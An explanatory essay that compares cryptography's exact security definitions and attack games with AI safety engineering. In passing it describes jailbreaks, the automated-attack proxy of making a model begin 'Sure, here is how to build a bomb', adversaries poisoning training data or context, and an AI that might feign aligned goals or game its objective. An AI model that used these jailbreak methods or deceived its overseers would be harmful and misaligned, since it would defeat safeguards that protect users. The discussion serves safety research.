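# Advantages cryptographers hold that AI safety engineers lack

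## What cryptographers and AI safety engineers each have to show

Cryptography is the study of methods for keeping messages secret, and for proving who wrote them, when somebody capable is trying to read or forge them. AI safety engineering is the much younger work of making artificial intelligence systems behave acceptably in use. Writers on AI safety often look to cryptography as a model because cryptographers try to build systems that withstand opponents cleverer than the designers, and some of those systems have held up for decades. But the two professions have to show quite different things about their systems, and cryptographers have methods for doing this that AI safety engineers mostly lack.

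### What a cryptographer delivers

Cryptographers call their basic components primitives. The most familiar primitive is the cipher, which uses a key (a secret string of random bits) to turn a readable message, the plaintext, into a scrambled one, the ciphertext. Anyone with the key can undo the scrambling, but everyone else should learn nothing useful from the ciphertext, even if they know exactly how the cipher works. Another primitive is the digital signature. The signer uses a private key to compute a number from each message, and anyone with the matching public key can check that number. A bank can then tell that a payment order came from the customer and that nobody altered it on the way. Larger systems, such as the encrypted connection between a browser and a website, combine several primitives.

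A cryptographer who offers such a scheme makes a claim about everyone who might attack it. *Introduction to Modern Cryptography*, a widely used textbook by Katz and Lindell, gives the general form of the claim: "no adversary of a specified power can achieve a specified break". The adversary is any attacker within the stated limits, including one whose methods nobody has thought of yet. The break is whatever counts as the attacker's success, such as working out something about the plaintext or forging a signature on a new message. Cryptographers usually write both down as a game. They call a scheme "broken" when somebody has demonstrated an attack that succeeds more often, or with fewer resources, than the designers claimed was possible.

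The limits are there because an attacker with unlimited time could try every key. A 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, and a machine that tried a billion billion of them each second would need roughly ten trillion years to try them all. So the designer states how much computing the attacker can do; Katz and Lindell suggest that decades on a supercomputer might be a reasonable figure. The designer also states what the attacker can obtain, which may be only intercepted ciphertexts or may include the encryption of any plaintext the attacker submits.

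The designer may not assume anything about how the attacker will use these powers. Katz and Lindell call this the "arbitrary adversary principle" and justify it by pointing to past designers who tried to foresee the attacker's strategy and repeatedly got it wrong.

This rules out the usual way of checking software, which is to run it and see whether it works. A scheme can decrypt messages correctly and produce ciphertext that looks random, but a skilled attacker can still break it in an afternoon. Such testing is enough for most other software, as Katz and Lindell point out, because its ordinary users are not trying to make it fail.

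### What an AI safety engineer delivers

AI safety engineers worry most about large language models and the programs that companies build around them. A language model takes in text and calculates a continuation, one fragment of a word at a time. The result depends on the model's weights, which are billions of numbers set by training rather than chosen by a person. During training, an algorithm runs the model on an example, measures how far the output is from the desired one, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this an enormous number of times. In later rounds, developers reward the answers that human raters or other models prefer, which turns the text predictor into an assistant that answers questions and refuses requests such as help making a nerve agent. Many of these assistants also run code and send messages.

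Alignment is the effort to make a model pursue what its developers intend, rather than something that merely resembled it during training. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its developers trained it to refuse, for example by presenting the request as fiction. Developers address both misalignment and jailbreaks with safeguards, which are any measures meant to keep behaviour acceptable, such as extra training or filters that check inputs and outputs.

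Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, reserve "safety" for unintended harm, such as wrong medical advice that a patient relies on, and "security" for deliberate attacks, which would include most jailbreaks. They acknowledge that the International AI Safety Report of 2025 also counts malicious use under safety. The comparison with cryptography needs this broader definition of safety, because the same model has to cope with both careless and hostile users.

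Lin and colleagues define AI safety as a system's property of avoiding unintended harmful outcomes despite uncertainty about its inputs, goals, training data and conditions of use. Unlike the cryptographers' formula, this definition specifies no attacker with a stated budget, and "harmful" has no agreed mathematical meaning. The range of uncertain inputs is also huge. If a model's vocabulary holds 100,000 word fragments, there are 10⁵⁰⁰ possible prompts of 100 fragments. Nearly all of them are gibberish, but nobody can list the ones that are not. The engineer therefore delivers a trained model and some evidence, gathered on a tiny sample of inputs, that it will behave acceptably on the rest.

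### Worst case and average case

Suppose a garden fence has one loose board. A child who kicks a ball at the fence a thousand times may never hit that board, and a parent who watched could fairly say that the fence stops balls. This is an average-case claim, because it holds for kicks that land more or less at random. A fox that pushes at each board every night will soon find the loose one and get through. To be sure the fence will keep the fox out, the parent has to know that no board is loose, which is a worst-case claim. The thousand kicks are hardly any evidence for that, even though they are decent evidence for the average-case claim.

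Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and one of the earliest writers on AI alignment, made the same point with numbers in a 2017 dialogue, *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia*. In his example, a program accepts one kilobyte of input, which allows about 10²⁴⁰⁰ different inputs, and 10¹⁰⁰ of those make it misbehave. Only one input in 10²³⁰⁰ is bad, so if the program is tested on a billion random inputs a second, the first failure should take about 10²²⁹¹ seconds to appear. The universe is about 4 × 10¹⁷ seconds old. By any average-case standard the program is perfect, but an attacker who understands it may be able to work out one of the bad inputs directly.

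Engineers already use different tools against accidental errors and deliberate attacks, and Lin and colleagues give an example from message transmission. To catch accidental noise on a line, the sender attaches a checksum, a short number computed from the message by a public formula. Noise will almost never change the message and the checksum in ways that match, but an attacker can simply change the message and compute a new checksum. To prevent this, the sender computes the number with a secret key, so that nobody without the key can produce a matching one.

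The claims also differ in logical form, which Yudkowsky's *AI safety mindset* describes using the notation of mathematical logic as a metaphor. A bridge builder has to find one design that stands up, a claim of the form "there exists a design such that it works" (Σ₁). A cryptographer has to find a design that withstands every attack within the opponents' reach, a claim of the form "there exists a design such that, for all attacks, the attack fails" (Σ₂). The added "for all" makes the cryptographer's job harder. It also makes success harder to recognise, because even a long list of failed attacks does not cover the attacks nobody has tried.

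Even a cryptographer's worst case includes luck, since no scheme can stop an attacker from guessing a 128-bit key on the first try. The claim is that, when the key is chosen at random, no strategy within the limits does appreciably better than the designers said. "Worst" therefore refers only to the attacker's choice of strategy.

An AI developer sometimes needs only the average-case claim. If an assistant gives a bad recipe once in ten thousand requests, the developer needs to know only that rate and can measure it with a large sample. The rate is much less informative when people are searching for exceptions, because anyone who finds one working jailbreak can use it and post it for everyone else. If a model refuses 9,990 out of 10,000 harmful requests in a test, the result shows how it handles similar requests, but a determined user will try different ones.

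### Where the comparison comes from

People in AI safety were drawn to cryptography before language models became a concern. In 2012 Wei Dai, a cryptographer and programmer, opened a post called *Work on Security Instead of Friendliness?* with a quotation from a sceptic who thought talk of AI goals hopelessly vague. The sceptic argued that if computer security could become as strong as the best ciphers, it would not matter how smart a piece of software was or what goals it had. The appeal is that a cipher's security claim covers every attacker within the stated limits, however clever. Yudkowsky's dialogue makes the related point that an enemy's cleverness is irrelevant if a system has no way of misbehaving at all.

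The best-known form of the comparison comes from Yudkowsky's page *AI safety mindset*, which he and others last edited in August 2017. The page compares the strain of designing a smarter-than-human AI that does not turn adversarial to the strain cryptographers face from an intelligent opponent. The "mindset" is what the cryptographer Bruce Schneier called the security mindset, the habit of asking how a thing could be made to fail.

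Yudkowsky compares AI safety to cryptography mainly because a powerful AI system searches. It looks for the highest score on whatever measure of success its designers give it, so designers who expect a particular result are assuming that no other result scores higher. He gives the example of the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, who suggested that an AI built to improve its compression of sensory data would be moved to do science and make art. Both activities uncover patterns, which allow a shorter description of what one perceives. But the AI could score far higher by building devices that emit encrypted streams of zeros, which look like noise and resist compression, and then reveal the key, which lets the entire record shrink to almost nothing. The AI's search can find this flaw without an attacker. Yudkowsky also argues that most earlier proposals for AI safety turned out to be incomplete,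 so the next one probably is too.

The analogy has limits, and Yudkowsky states the most important one himself, which is that the AI is not an adversary if everything goes right. A cryptographer assumes an attacker exists and builds a scheme to withstand it, whereas Yudkowsky wants AI designers to avoid creating the attacker at all. He treats containing a hostile superintelligence as a fallback at best. He also does not claim on the page that a cryptographer's proofs would carry over to a trained model. He recommends formal reasoning where it is available and concedes that it is not available for parts of the problem.

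A commenter on Arbital, the wiki where *AI safety mindset* first appeared, thought that even this claimed too much. The commenter separated two worries. Designers may ask for one thing, get exactly that, and regret it, as in the compression example. Or they may train a system toward one goal and end up with a system that pursues a different goal, one that happened to fit the intended goal during training. The commenter found caution about the first worry easy to defend, but thought the page merely asserted that the second resembles a contest with an intelligent attacker. The reply made a narrower claim, that AI safety is hard for some of the same reasons as cryptography, although the cases are not exactly alike. It added that a sufficiently advanced system with the wrong goal might deliberately pretend to have the right one, in which case its designers would face something quite close to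 an opponent.

The same commenter doubted that maximum suspicion is the right place to start, and guessed that early cryptographers did well to look first for ideas that made secure communication practical at all. Quintin Pope, another critic, goes further in *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*. He argues that most fields, including child-rearing, get along without a security mindset, and that developers training a model don't face adversaries like those who attack computer systems. This is a reasonable point about training, but it has less force once the model is public, because users who hunt for jailbreaks are adversaries in the ordinary cryptographic sense.

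### Four advantages against two

Cryptographers can define exactly what "secure" means for a given scheme, including what the attacker may do and what counts as a successful attack. For many schemes, they can also prove that any successful attack would solve a well-studied mathematical problem for which no feasible method is known. Their primitives are small and fully specified, so a reader can follow every step on paper. They can draw on decades of published attempts by outsiders to break the same fixed designs.

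AI developers have white-box access, meaning they can read and change a model's weights, its training and its internal activations (the intermediate numbers it computes on the way to an answer), as well as see its inputs and outputs. They can also repeatedly train, test and correct the model, both before and after release.

The developer lacks a formal safety property, which is a mathematical condition on the system's behaviour that, if met, would mean the system is safe in some stated sense. The question is whether this lack outweighs the developer's ability to look inside the system and try again.

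## Exact definitions of security in cryptography

In the early 1980s, cryptographers began to replace the common idea of security, that nobody can decrypt a message without the key, with exact definitions. They did so because a scheme can fit the common idea and still reveal a good deal about the message.

Bellare and Rogaway, in *Symmetric Encryption*, a chapter of their course notes, consider several informal definitions and show where each one fails. The weakest requires only that the attacker cannot find the key. A "cipher" that sends every message unencrypted meets this requirement, because it never uses the key. A better definition requires that the attacker cannot recover the message, but part of a message can be valuable too. Suppose an investor sends a broker one bit for each stock on an agreed list, with 1 for "buy" and 0 for "sell". An attacker who works out only the first bit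 knows whether the investor is buying or selling the first stock, and one who works out only the sum of the bits knows how many stocks the investor is buying.

On the other hand, requiring that the attacker know nothing about the message would be too strict, because attackers often know something in advance, such as that it is in English or starts with a standard header. Encryption can at most ensure that seeing the ciphertext adds nothing to what they already know.

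Goldwasser and Micali defined this last idea mathematically in *Probabilistic Encryption* (1984). They were motivated partly by the problem of playing cards over the telephone, where a game is ruined if an encrypted card reveals even its colour. Their definition, called semantic security, requires that anything an eavesdropper can efficiently compute about a message from its ciphertext, the eavesdropper could also efficiently compute without the ciphertext. This is hard to check directly because it covers every property a message might have. They therefore described a simpler test, in which the eavesdropper tries to tell the encryptions of two messages apart, and proved that any scheme that passes it is semantically secure. Roughly, if ciphertexts revealed whether a card is red, an attacker could pick one red card and one black card and tell their encryptions apart.

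### The chosen-plaintext game

Cryptographers now usually present the two-message test as a game between a referee and the adversary, which is formally just a program. For a cipher with a shared secret key, it goes like this:

1. The referee picks a random key and tosses a fair coin to choose a bit *b*, which is 0 or 1. The adversary sees neither.
2. The adversary asks the referee to encrypt any messages it likes. It can choose each message after seeing the previous ciphertexts.
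3. The adversary submits two messages of equal length, *M*₀ and *M*₁.
4. The referee encrypts *M*₀ if *b* = 0 and *M*₁ if *b* = 1, and hands over the ciphertext.
5. The adversary may ask for more encryptions, including encryptions of *M*₀ and *M*₁. It then outputs a guess *b*′, and wins if *b*′ = *b*.

Cryptographers call this a chosen-plaintext attack because the adversary chooses what the referee encrypts. Bellare and Rogaway use a slightly more general version, in which the adversary submits many pairs of messages and the referee either always encrypts the left message or always encrypts the right one. An adversary that wants an ordinary encryption of a message can submit it as both halves of a pair.

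The two messages must have equal length because most ciphers produce longer ciphertexts for longer messages. Without this rule, an adversary could submit a short message and a long one and defeat almost any practical scheme by checking the length of the ciphertext. The definition therefore explicitly allows a cipher to reveal a message's length, and users who need to hide the length have to pad their messages.

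Real attackers can sometimes choose what gets encrypted. For example, an attacker who emails a company can sometimes watch the company encrypt that same email on its way to another office. Rogaway (2004), in *On the Role of Definitions in and Beyond Cryptography*, gives a more general reason to let the adversary choose so much. He points out that a scheme that satisfies a strong definition satisfies the weaker ones too, and argues that for basic components, a simple and pessimistic definition works better than a complicated one that tries to match what real attackers can do.

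### Advantage, and what counts as a break

An adversary that guesses at random wins half of its games, so cryptographers measure how much better than this it does. Bellare and Rogaway define the advantage of an adversary *A* as

Adv(*A*) = 2 · Pr[*b*′ = *b*] − 1

where Pr[*b*′ = *b*] is the probability that *A* guesses correctly. Under this convention, blind guessing has advantage 0 and an adversary that always wins has advantage 1. (Some authors leave out the rescaling and use Pr[*b*′ = *b*] − ½, which makes their figures half as large.)

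There is a second way to write the same quantity. Let *p*₁ be the probability that the adversary answers 1 when the referee encrypts *M*₁, and let *p*₀ be the probability that it answers 1 when the referee encrypts *M*₀. Each case comes up half the time, and the adversary is right with probability *p*₁ in the first and 1 − *p*₀ in the second. So

Pr[*b*′ = *b*] = ½*p*₁ + ½(1 − *p*₀) = ½ + ½(*p*₁ − *p*₀)

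and the advantage is simply *p*₁ − *p*₀. An adversary that answers 1 in 60% of the games where that is correct, and in 40% of the games where it is wrong, wins 60% of its games and has an advantage of 0.2. If the advantage comes out negative, the adversary can do better by reversing its answers.

No practical cipher keeps the advantage at exactly zero. Claude Shannon showed that perfect secrecy is possible but requires a key as long as all the messages combined. With a shorter key, an adversary that runs longer can always do a little better. A security claim therefore relates the advantage to the adversary's resources, which Bellare and Rogaway measure by its running time, the number of encryptions it requests and the total length of its messages.

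Suppose the designers of a cipher claim that no adversary can get an advantage above 2⁻⁴⁰ with 2⁸⁰ steps of computation and 2³⁰ requested encryptions. If somebody then describes an adversary that stays within those limits and has an advantage of 2⁻²⁰, the cipher is broken, even though an advantage of about one in a million might be useless to a thief.

The designers in this example stated their limits as numbers, which cryptographers call concrete security. In the older, asymptotic approach, the cipher comes in versions with longer and longer keys. It counts as secure if every adversary whose running time grows at most polynomially in the key length *n* has a "negligible" advantage, meaning it eventually drops below 1/*n*ᶜ for every constant *c*. This approach gives a yes-or-no answer but reveals little about any particular key length. Concrete security has no official line between secure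 and insecure, and Rogaway is content to let users decide how much advantage they can tolerate.

### Encrypting AA and AB

Many ciphers work on blocks of a fixed size. AES, the standard cipher in web browsers, takes 128 bits at a time, or 16 ordinary characters. The simplest way to encrypt a longer message is to cut it into blocks and encrypt each block separately under the same key. Cryptographers call this electronic codebook mode, or ECB.

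ECB loses the game even if nobody can recover a single block encrypted with AES without the key. The adversary picks two different blocks, A and B, and submits the two-block messages AA and AB. If the referee encrypts AA, the two halves of the ciphertext are identical, because the same block under the same key always gives the same result. If the referee encrypts AB, the halves differ, because otherwise the receiver could not tell A from B when decrypting. The adversary compares the halves and is right every time, so its advantage is 1. It needs only one ciphertext and almost no computing, and it wins without learning the key or being able to decrypt an unknown block.

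The definition "cannot be decrypted" does not cover this weakness, which matters in practice. If the investor sends the broker either a "buy" block or a "sell" block each morning, an eavesdropper can see which days had the same order. Once one order becomes public, the eavesdropper can read all of them. Replacing AES with a better cipher would not help, because the fault is in how ECB uses the cipher.

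Any scheme that always encrypts the same message in the same way fails the test. The adversary asks for the encryption of some message Y, submits the pair X and Y, and checks whether the new ciphertext matches the one it already has. Public-key encryption makes this even easier, because anyone can encrypt both messages with the public key and compare the results with the ciphertext. Goldwasser and Micali concluded that deterministic schemes such as basic RSA, the best-known public-key cipher, could not pass their test, although nobody knew how to break RSA in the ordinary sense. A good scheme has to give each message many possible ciphertexts, unlike the secret codes most people imagine.

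A common remedy for ECB is cipher-block chaining, or CBC. Before encrypting each block, the sender combines it with the previous ciphertext block using XOR, an operation that compares two strings bit by bit and writes 1 where they differ. Since the first block has no previous block, the sender combines it with a fresh random string and sends that string with the ciphertext. The adversary that submits AA and AB now gains almost nothing, because the two A blocks are different by the time the cipher encrypts them.

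Bellare and Rogaway show that replacing the random string with a counter makes the scheme insecure, even though a counter also changes with every message. Suppose the counter starts at 0. The adversary first asks for the encryption of the block 0, so the sender XORs it with the counter and encrypts the result, which is 0. The adversary then submits the one-block messages 0 and 1, when the counter is at 1. If the referee picks message 1, the XOR of 1 with 1 is 0, so the cipher encrypts 0 again and the encrypted block is the same as before. If the referee picks message 0, the block is different. The adversary wins every time because it can predict the counter and choose a message that cancels it. Few people would spot this flaw by looking at ciphertexts, but the game defines exactly what an attacker has to achieve.

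### What a definition buys

According to Rogaway, before the early 1980s cryptographers could gain confidence in a scheme only by watching clever people fail to break it. They might also disagree about whether somebody had succeeded. With a definition, someone who claims a break presents an adversary, and others can check its advantage. Anyone can run the attack on ECB, and even a small advantage will show up if the attack is fast enough to repeat many times. An adversary with an advantage of 0.01 wins 50.5% of its games, and a hundred thousand games would usually be enough to distinguish that from luck.

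Definitions also help people find attacks. Authenticated encryption both hides a message and lets the receiver detect forgeries. When the US National Security Agency (NSA) released an authenticated encryption scheme called dual counter mode, Rogaway broke it in less than a day. In *An Obsession with Definitions*, Rogaway (2019) recalls that it took him minutes, and that the agency had described the scheme as the result of a year and a half of work. He does not consider himself a skilled cryptanalyst, and he credits his success to knowing the definition of authenticated encryption, which he thinks the scheme's designers did not. This is his own account, and he has spent much of his career promoting definitions. But Donescu, Gligor and Wagner also broke the scheme right away, so it was not difficult to break for people who knew what to look for.

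That definition was only about a year old. Engineers had wanted secrecy and authenticity together for decades, and they assumed they could get both by combining a good cipher with a good authentication method. But there are several ways to combine them, and some are insecure. According to Rogaway, hardly anyone had noticed that there was something to define.

A shared definition also lets cryptographers compare rival schemes. In counter mode, for example, the sender encrypts a run of successive numbers and combines the results with the message. Each run can start from a random number or continue from where the last message stopped. Random runs will occasionally overlap, and an adversary can then learn something about both messages, so the adversary's advantage grows as the sender encrypts more data. Continued runs never overlap, so the adversary's advantage is measurably smaller under the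 same definition. A public competition called CAESAR attracted dozens of authenticated encryption schemes designed to meet a single definition.

The game does not specify how the adversary arrives at its guess, so a bound on the adversary's advantage also covers attacks not yet invented. Cryptographers still need separate arguments, including proofs, to show that a particular scheme satisfies a definition.

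### When the definition is too weak

A definition can be exact and still describe the wrong goal. Goldwasser and Micali defined security against a "passive line-tapper", who intercepts ciphertexts and tries to work out what they contain. Others soon proposed alternatives, and Sloan (1986), in *The Notion of Security for Probabilistic Public-key Cryptosystems*, counted three very different formal definitions, two by Goldwasser and Micali and one by the computer scientist Andrew Yao. *Psst—It's The Definition*, a draft blog post about the major award Goldwasser and Micali later won, says they won it mostly for creating the right definition of security, though the definition needed some work after their first paper.

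Real attackers can send ciphertexts of their own and see how the receiver reacts, which the passive eavesdropper model leaves out. In a chosen-ciphertext attack, the adversary can also ask the referee to decrypt any ciphertext except the one it is trying to identify. Cryptographers knew about such attacks in the 1990s but often regarded them as theoretical, because a sensible receiver would not decrypt messages for an attacker.

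In 1998 Daniel Bleichenbacher showed in *Chosen Ciphertext Attacks Against Protocols Based on the RSA Encryption Standard PKCS* that an attacker needs only one bit of information from each decryption. His main example was SSL 3.0, which protected web connections. The browser chose a secret, encrypted it with the server's public RSA key and sent it to the server, and both sides derived their encryption keys from it. Before encrypting the secret, the browser put it into a standard format that began with the bytes 00 and 02, followed by random padding. If a decrypted message had the wrong format, the server sent back an error.

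RSA treats the formatted message as a large number *m* and computes the ciphertext *c* = *m*ᵉ mod *n*, where *e* and *n* are public and "mod *n*" means the remainder after division by *n*. An attacker who has recorded *c* can choose a number *s* and send the server *c* · *s*ᵉ mod *n*. This decrypts to *m* · *s* mod *n*, since multiplying the ciphertexts multiplies the messages. The server usually reports an error, but if it doesn't, the attacker knows that *m* · *s* mod *n* begins with 00 and 02 and so lies in a narrow, known range. Each ciphertext the server accepts narrows down the possible values of *m*.

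The attacker needs most of the tries for the first few acceptances, because a random ciphertext passes the check only about once in a few hundred thousand tries, by Bleichenbacher's estimate. Once a single range of candidates remains, the attacker can choose *s* so that about a dozen tries are enough to halve the range. For a 1024-bit key, he estimated that the whole attack would need about 2²⁰ (roughly a million) ciphertexts. His analysis relied on some informal assumptions about probability, but he also implemented the attack and confirmed that it worked. The strong authentication later in the SSL handshake did not prevent the attack, because by then the attacker already had the server's response.

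Random padding had fixed the obvious problem of equal messages giving equal ciphertexts. But SSL also needed protection against chosen-ciphertext attacks, which the chosen-plaintext game does not test for. Bleichenbacher noted that a server could make his attack impractical by also checking a version number inside the message and sending the same error for every failure, but he would not have called the protocol secure even then.

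Sometimes the definition itself is wrong. Mihir Bellare and Phillip Rogaway published a definition of security for protocols that give two computers a shared key. The cryptographer Charles Rackoff then found a protocol that met the definition but was unsafe for some of its intended uses. Bellare and Rogaway traced the problem to a rule that the adversary's attempt to identify the key had to be its last move, and they removed the rule.

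A more recent definition had spread further by the time anyone objected to it. Many encryption schemes need a nonce, a number that the sender must never use twice, but senders sometimes reuse one by accident. In 2012 Fleischmann, Forler and Lucks proposed a definition, which Rogaway calls OAE1, for schemes that encrypt a long message piece by piece and are supposed to withstand nonce reuse. Within two years, a dozen entries in the CAESAR competition claimed to satisfy it.

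But an OAE1 scheme can leak a secret if the sender reuses a nonce and the attacker can put text in front of the secret. If the cipher uses 16-byte blocks, the attacker adds 15 known bytes, leaving one unknown byte in the first block. The attacker then tries all 256 values for that byte, sees which one produces the same encrypted block, and repeats this for the next byte. ECB has much the same weakness. Rogaway concedes that perhaps no scheme that encrypts piece by piece can avoid such attacks, in which case people had expected too much of OAE1. His other complaints included that the receiver had to wait for the whole message before decrypting any of it. In 2015 he and his colleagues published a replacement, OAE2, with a different account of what the scheme is supposed to do. He warns that criticising an established definition is difficult, because people have built so much other work on it.

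### Attacks outside the game

In all these games, the adversary sends requests and receives answers but cannot observe how the referee computes them. Actual computers take time to calculate, draw electrical power and give off radiation, and Rogaway acknowledges that the standard mathematical model leaves all of this out. Cryptographers call such sources of information side channels. For example, a chip may do an extra multiplication whenever it reaches a 1 in the secret key, and someone who measures its power use closely enough may be able to read off the key, even if the scheme satisfies its definition of security.

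Bleichenbacher's attack also has a side-channel version. Suppose a server checks the format of a decrypted message, verifies a digital signature only if the format is correct, and sends the same rejection if either check fails. The attacker can still learn whether the format was correct, because the server takes longer to reject a message when it has to check the signature. Paul Kocher had described a timing attack on RSA in 1996. His attack relied on differences in the time taken by single multiplications, so Bleichenbacher expected his own version to be much easier to carry out.

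The claim about attacks not yet invented therefore covers every possible way of using the answers that the game provides, but not an attacker who finds another source of information. Defenders of exact definitions can reply that the rules are at least written down, so people can see what is missing and repair it. After an attack like Bleichenbacher's, they can check whether the game lets the adversary submit ciphertexts, find that it does not, and move to one that does. Rogaway cites work by Micali and Reyzin that tries to bring physical leakage into the mathematics as well.

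The reply is a good one, but it is more useful after an attack than before it. The rules of the chosen-plaintext game do not list what they ignore, so reading them would not prompt someone who had never thought about power consumption to consider it. Once a leak is discovered, however, the written rules provide a quick way to check whether the security claim covers it.

Cryptographers can also write known leaks into a definition. The equal-length rule is a simple example. Rogaway and his colleagues wrote a more elaborate definition for garbled circuits, which let one party run a computation on disguised data. Garbled circuits usually reveal something about the computation, such as its size or how its parts connect, so the definition includes a function that specifies exactly what the scheme may reveal. The adversary wins only by learning more than that.

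Security becomes harder to define exactly as the goal becomes more complicated. Rogaway wrote in 2004 that cryptography faced a "crisis of complexity", in which definitions and proofs for ambitious tasks no longer convinced him. Fifteen years later he was struggling to define security for onion encryption, which wraps a message in several layers so that each computer along a route removes one. He could describe the basic game in about six lines of code, but an adversary could win it by passing a message through the network and recognising it at the other end. The rules needed to exclude such trivial wins were so complicated that he found it hard to check whether they were right. Anyone writing such a game for an AI system has to define acceptable behaviour, which is a far less clear-cut goal than onion encryption.

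## Formal safety properties for AI systems

At the end of a chosen-plaintext game, the referee compares two bits to see whether the adversary has won. A similar game for a chatbot would need some way to decide whether an answer was acceptable. Nicholas Carlini explained why this is difficult in *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, a talk to AI alignment researchers. Suppose a developer wants a model never to explain how to build a bomb. The developer would need a mathematical function that equals 1 whenever the model gives such instructions and 0 otherwise. Carlini, who has spent years breaking defences for machine learning systems, said he did not know how to write this function.

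He compared the problem with an older one from his own field, attacks on image classifiers. An attacker can change a photograph of a tabby cat so slightly that people see no difference, but the classifier labels it guacamole with 99% confidence. The attack succeeds if the label changes, so nobody has to judge the result. The attacker can change the pixels in small steps to increase the classifier's error, just as training changes the weights in small steps to reduce it. The error changes smoothly, so the attacker can tell whether each step helped. Even if somebody managed to write a function that jumped from 0 to 1 when bomb instructions appeared, it would give no such guidance.

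People who automate attacks on chatbots use a proxy for success, such as the probability that the model begins its answer with "Sure, here is how to build a bomb". That probability is exact and changes smoothly. But a model can begin this way and continue with nonsense, or leave out the opening and give instructions that work. Even if an attacker fails to raise the probability, another prompt may still succeed.

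Shafi Goldwasser, who defined semantic security with Micali, ran into the same obstacle when she considered applying cryptography to alignment. She looked the term up on Wikipedia and found "aligning with human values". "I don't even know what that means," she said in Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025), explaining that human values seemed to her "a moving target".

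Some researchers do write formulas for alignment, but they leave undefined what counts as harmful, which is the difficult part. *AlphaAlign* (2025), which describes a way of training models to refuse, divides all prompts into a harmful set and a benign set. An ideal model refuses every prompt in the first and helps with every prompt in the second. The formula is exact, but it takes the two sets as given. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025) likewise defines alignment as processing acceptable prompts and blocking undesirable ones, but acknowledges that there is no universal definition of good and bad behaviour.

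### The AIOracle framework

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (Villa, Kohno and colleagues, 2026) sets out a complete security game in the cryptographers' style. It describes any chatbot, classifier or agent as an AIOracle with two phases. In the first, LEARN, the developer draws training data from a huge set called the source and trains a model over several rounds. In the second, INFER, the model receives the user's prompt and a context, which may include the developer's instructions, stored documents or the output of other programs, and returns a result. For an agent, the result is code that another program runs.

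The framework also needs a predicate, a function that returns only true (1) or false (0). Villa and colleagues call it φ. It takes a prompt, a context and a result, and returns 1 if the result is correct, useful and harmless. With φ in place, the first game tests what they call completeness:

1. The developer's algorithms train the model on data from the source.
2. An efficient algorithm *B*, which can read the source but cannot see the model, chooses a prompt and a context.
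3. The model computes a result.
4. The game returns φ(prompt, context, result).

An AIOracle is *p*-complete if, for every efficient *B*, the game returns 1 with probability at least *p*. Villa and colleagues intend this to describe behaviour when nobody is attacking, but the condition is stricter, because "every efficient *B*" includes an algorithm that always prints a jailbreak copied from an internet forum. If that jailbreak nearly always works, *p* is close to 0, however well the model serves everyone else.

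The security game gives the adversary more to work with. Depending on the version, it may see the model, tamper with the training data, insert text into the context or query the model as often as it likes. It then chooses the final prompt and wins if φ returns 0. A second predicate, ψ, excludes trivial wins, such as training the model to believe that elephants can fly and then asking whether they can. The advantage is

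Adv = Pr[the adversary wins] − (1 − *p*)

so an adversary that gets an unacceptable result in 30% of its games against a 0.98-complete AIOracle has an advantage of 0.28. The subtraction means that a security claim is worth little without a high *p*. An AIOracle that always gives terrible answers has *p* = 0, and no adversary can have a positive advantage against it.

The games closely resemble those for encryption except in the step that evaluates φ. Villa and colleagues write that φ is "not implementable", because neither correctness nor usefulness can be defined algorithmically for a system with so many purposes. If a user asks "what is my next meeting?" and the assistant replies that it is the one after the current meeting, the answer is correct but useless, and it takes a user to notice that. Harmlessness depends on whoever sets the objectives. A developer or government that wanted people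 to believe elephants can fly could write φ so that an answer saying so counted as acceptable.

Nobody can run the AIOracle game on a computer the way they can run the attack on ECB, because a person would have to take the place of φ at the last step.

The framework's main theorem is about combining two AIOracles. A "creative" one proposes a result, and a "boring" one accepts or rejects it, so the first might aim at helpfulness and the second at harmlessness. If they are *p*₁-complete and *p*₂-complete, the combination is *p*-complete with

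*p* ≥ *p*₁ + *p*₂ − 1

because, according to the proof, the combination fails only when one of its parts fails. Parts that succeed 99% and 98% of the time therefore give a system that succeeds at least 97% of the time. A similar sum bounds the adversary's advantage.

This argument never uses the meaning of φ. It would work equally well if the two parts had to produce answers without the letter "e" and answers shorter than a hundred words. The argument also has a gap. Suppose the creative part proposes something helpful but harmful and the boring part correctly rejects it. Neither part has failed, but the user gets an empty result, so the bound holds only if that result satisfies φ. But φ was supposed to specify, among other things, whether a refusal was the right response.

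If somebody could write φ as a fast program, developers could run it on every result and block the ones that failed, leaving much less to prove. Villa and colleagues find this point in a paper by Goldwasser and others, who therefore assume that neither the model nor its filter can consult the true standard of harm. In cryptography, the referee's check is trivial and the hard work is building a scheme that survives the game, whereas for a chatbot the check itself would be most of the safeguard. Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist who spent two years on alignment at OpenAI, raises a similar worry in *Theory and AI Alignment*. Some famous theorems show how a weak verifier can check the claims of a powerful but untrustworthy machine, but they all need a mathematical statement to check. He suggests that turning "this AI will be nice and will do what I want" into such a statement may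 be 90% of the problem.

### Robustness to small changes

Researchers have had more success with properties that do not require anyone to judge content. One of these says that small changes to an input should not change the output. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, define it through the largest change an attacker can cause:

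δ\*(*x*) = max *d*(*f*(*x*), *f*(*x*′)), over all *x*′ within distance *r* of *x*

Here *f* is the model, *x* is the original input and *d* measures how far apart two outputs are. For a classifier, *d* is 0 if the labels match and 1 if they differ, so δ\*(*x*) = 0 means that no permitted change alters the label.

In a common version, the attacker may change each pixel value by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. Even a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels then has up to about 10³⁷⁸⁰ permitted variants, far too many to test. A single misclassified variant shows that the classifier is not robust at *x*, but showing that it is robust requires a certificate, which is a proof covering all the variants at once. One method works through the network layer by layer and calculates the lowest and highest value that each internal number could take if every pixel varied within its limits. If the lowest possible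 score for "cat" is still above the highest possible score for every other label, no permitted change can make the classifier choose a different label.

These ranges are usually too wide because the method allows combinations of values that cannot occur together. A classifier may therefore be robust even when the certificate doesn't show it. Computing δ\* exactly is infeasible for most practical networks. Schwinn and colleagues report that most certification methods either do not scale to large datasets or need a lot of extra computation, and they expect language models to make both problems worse.

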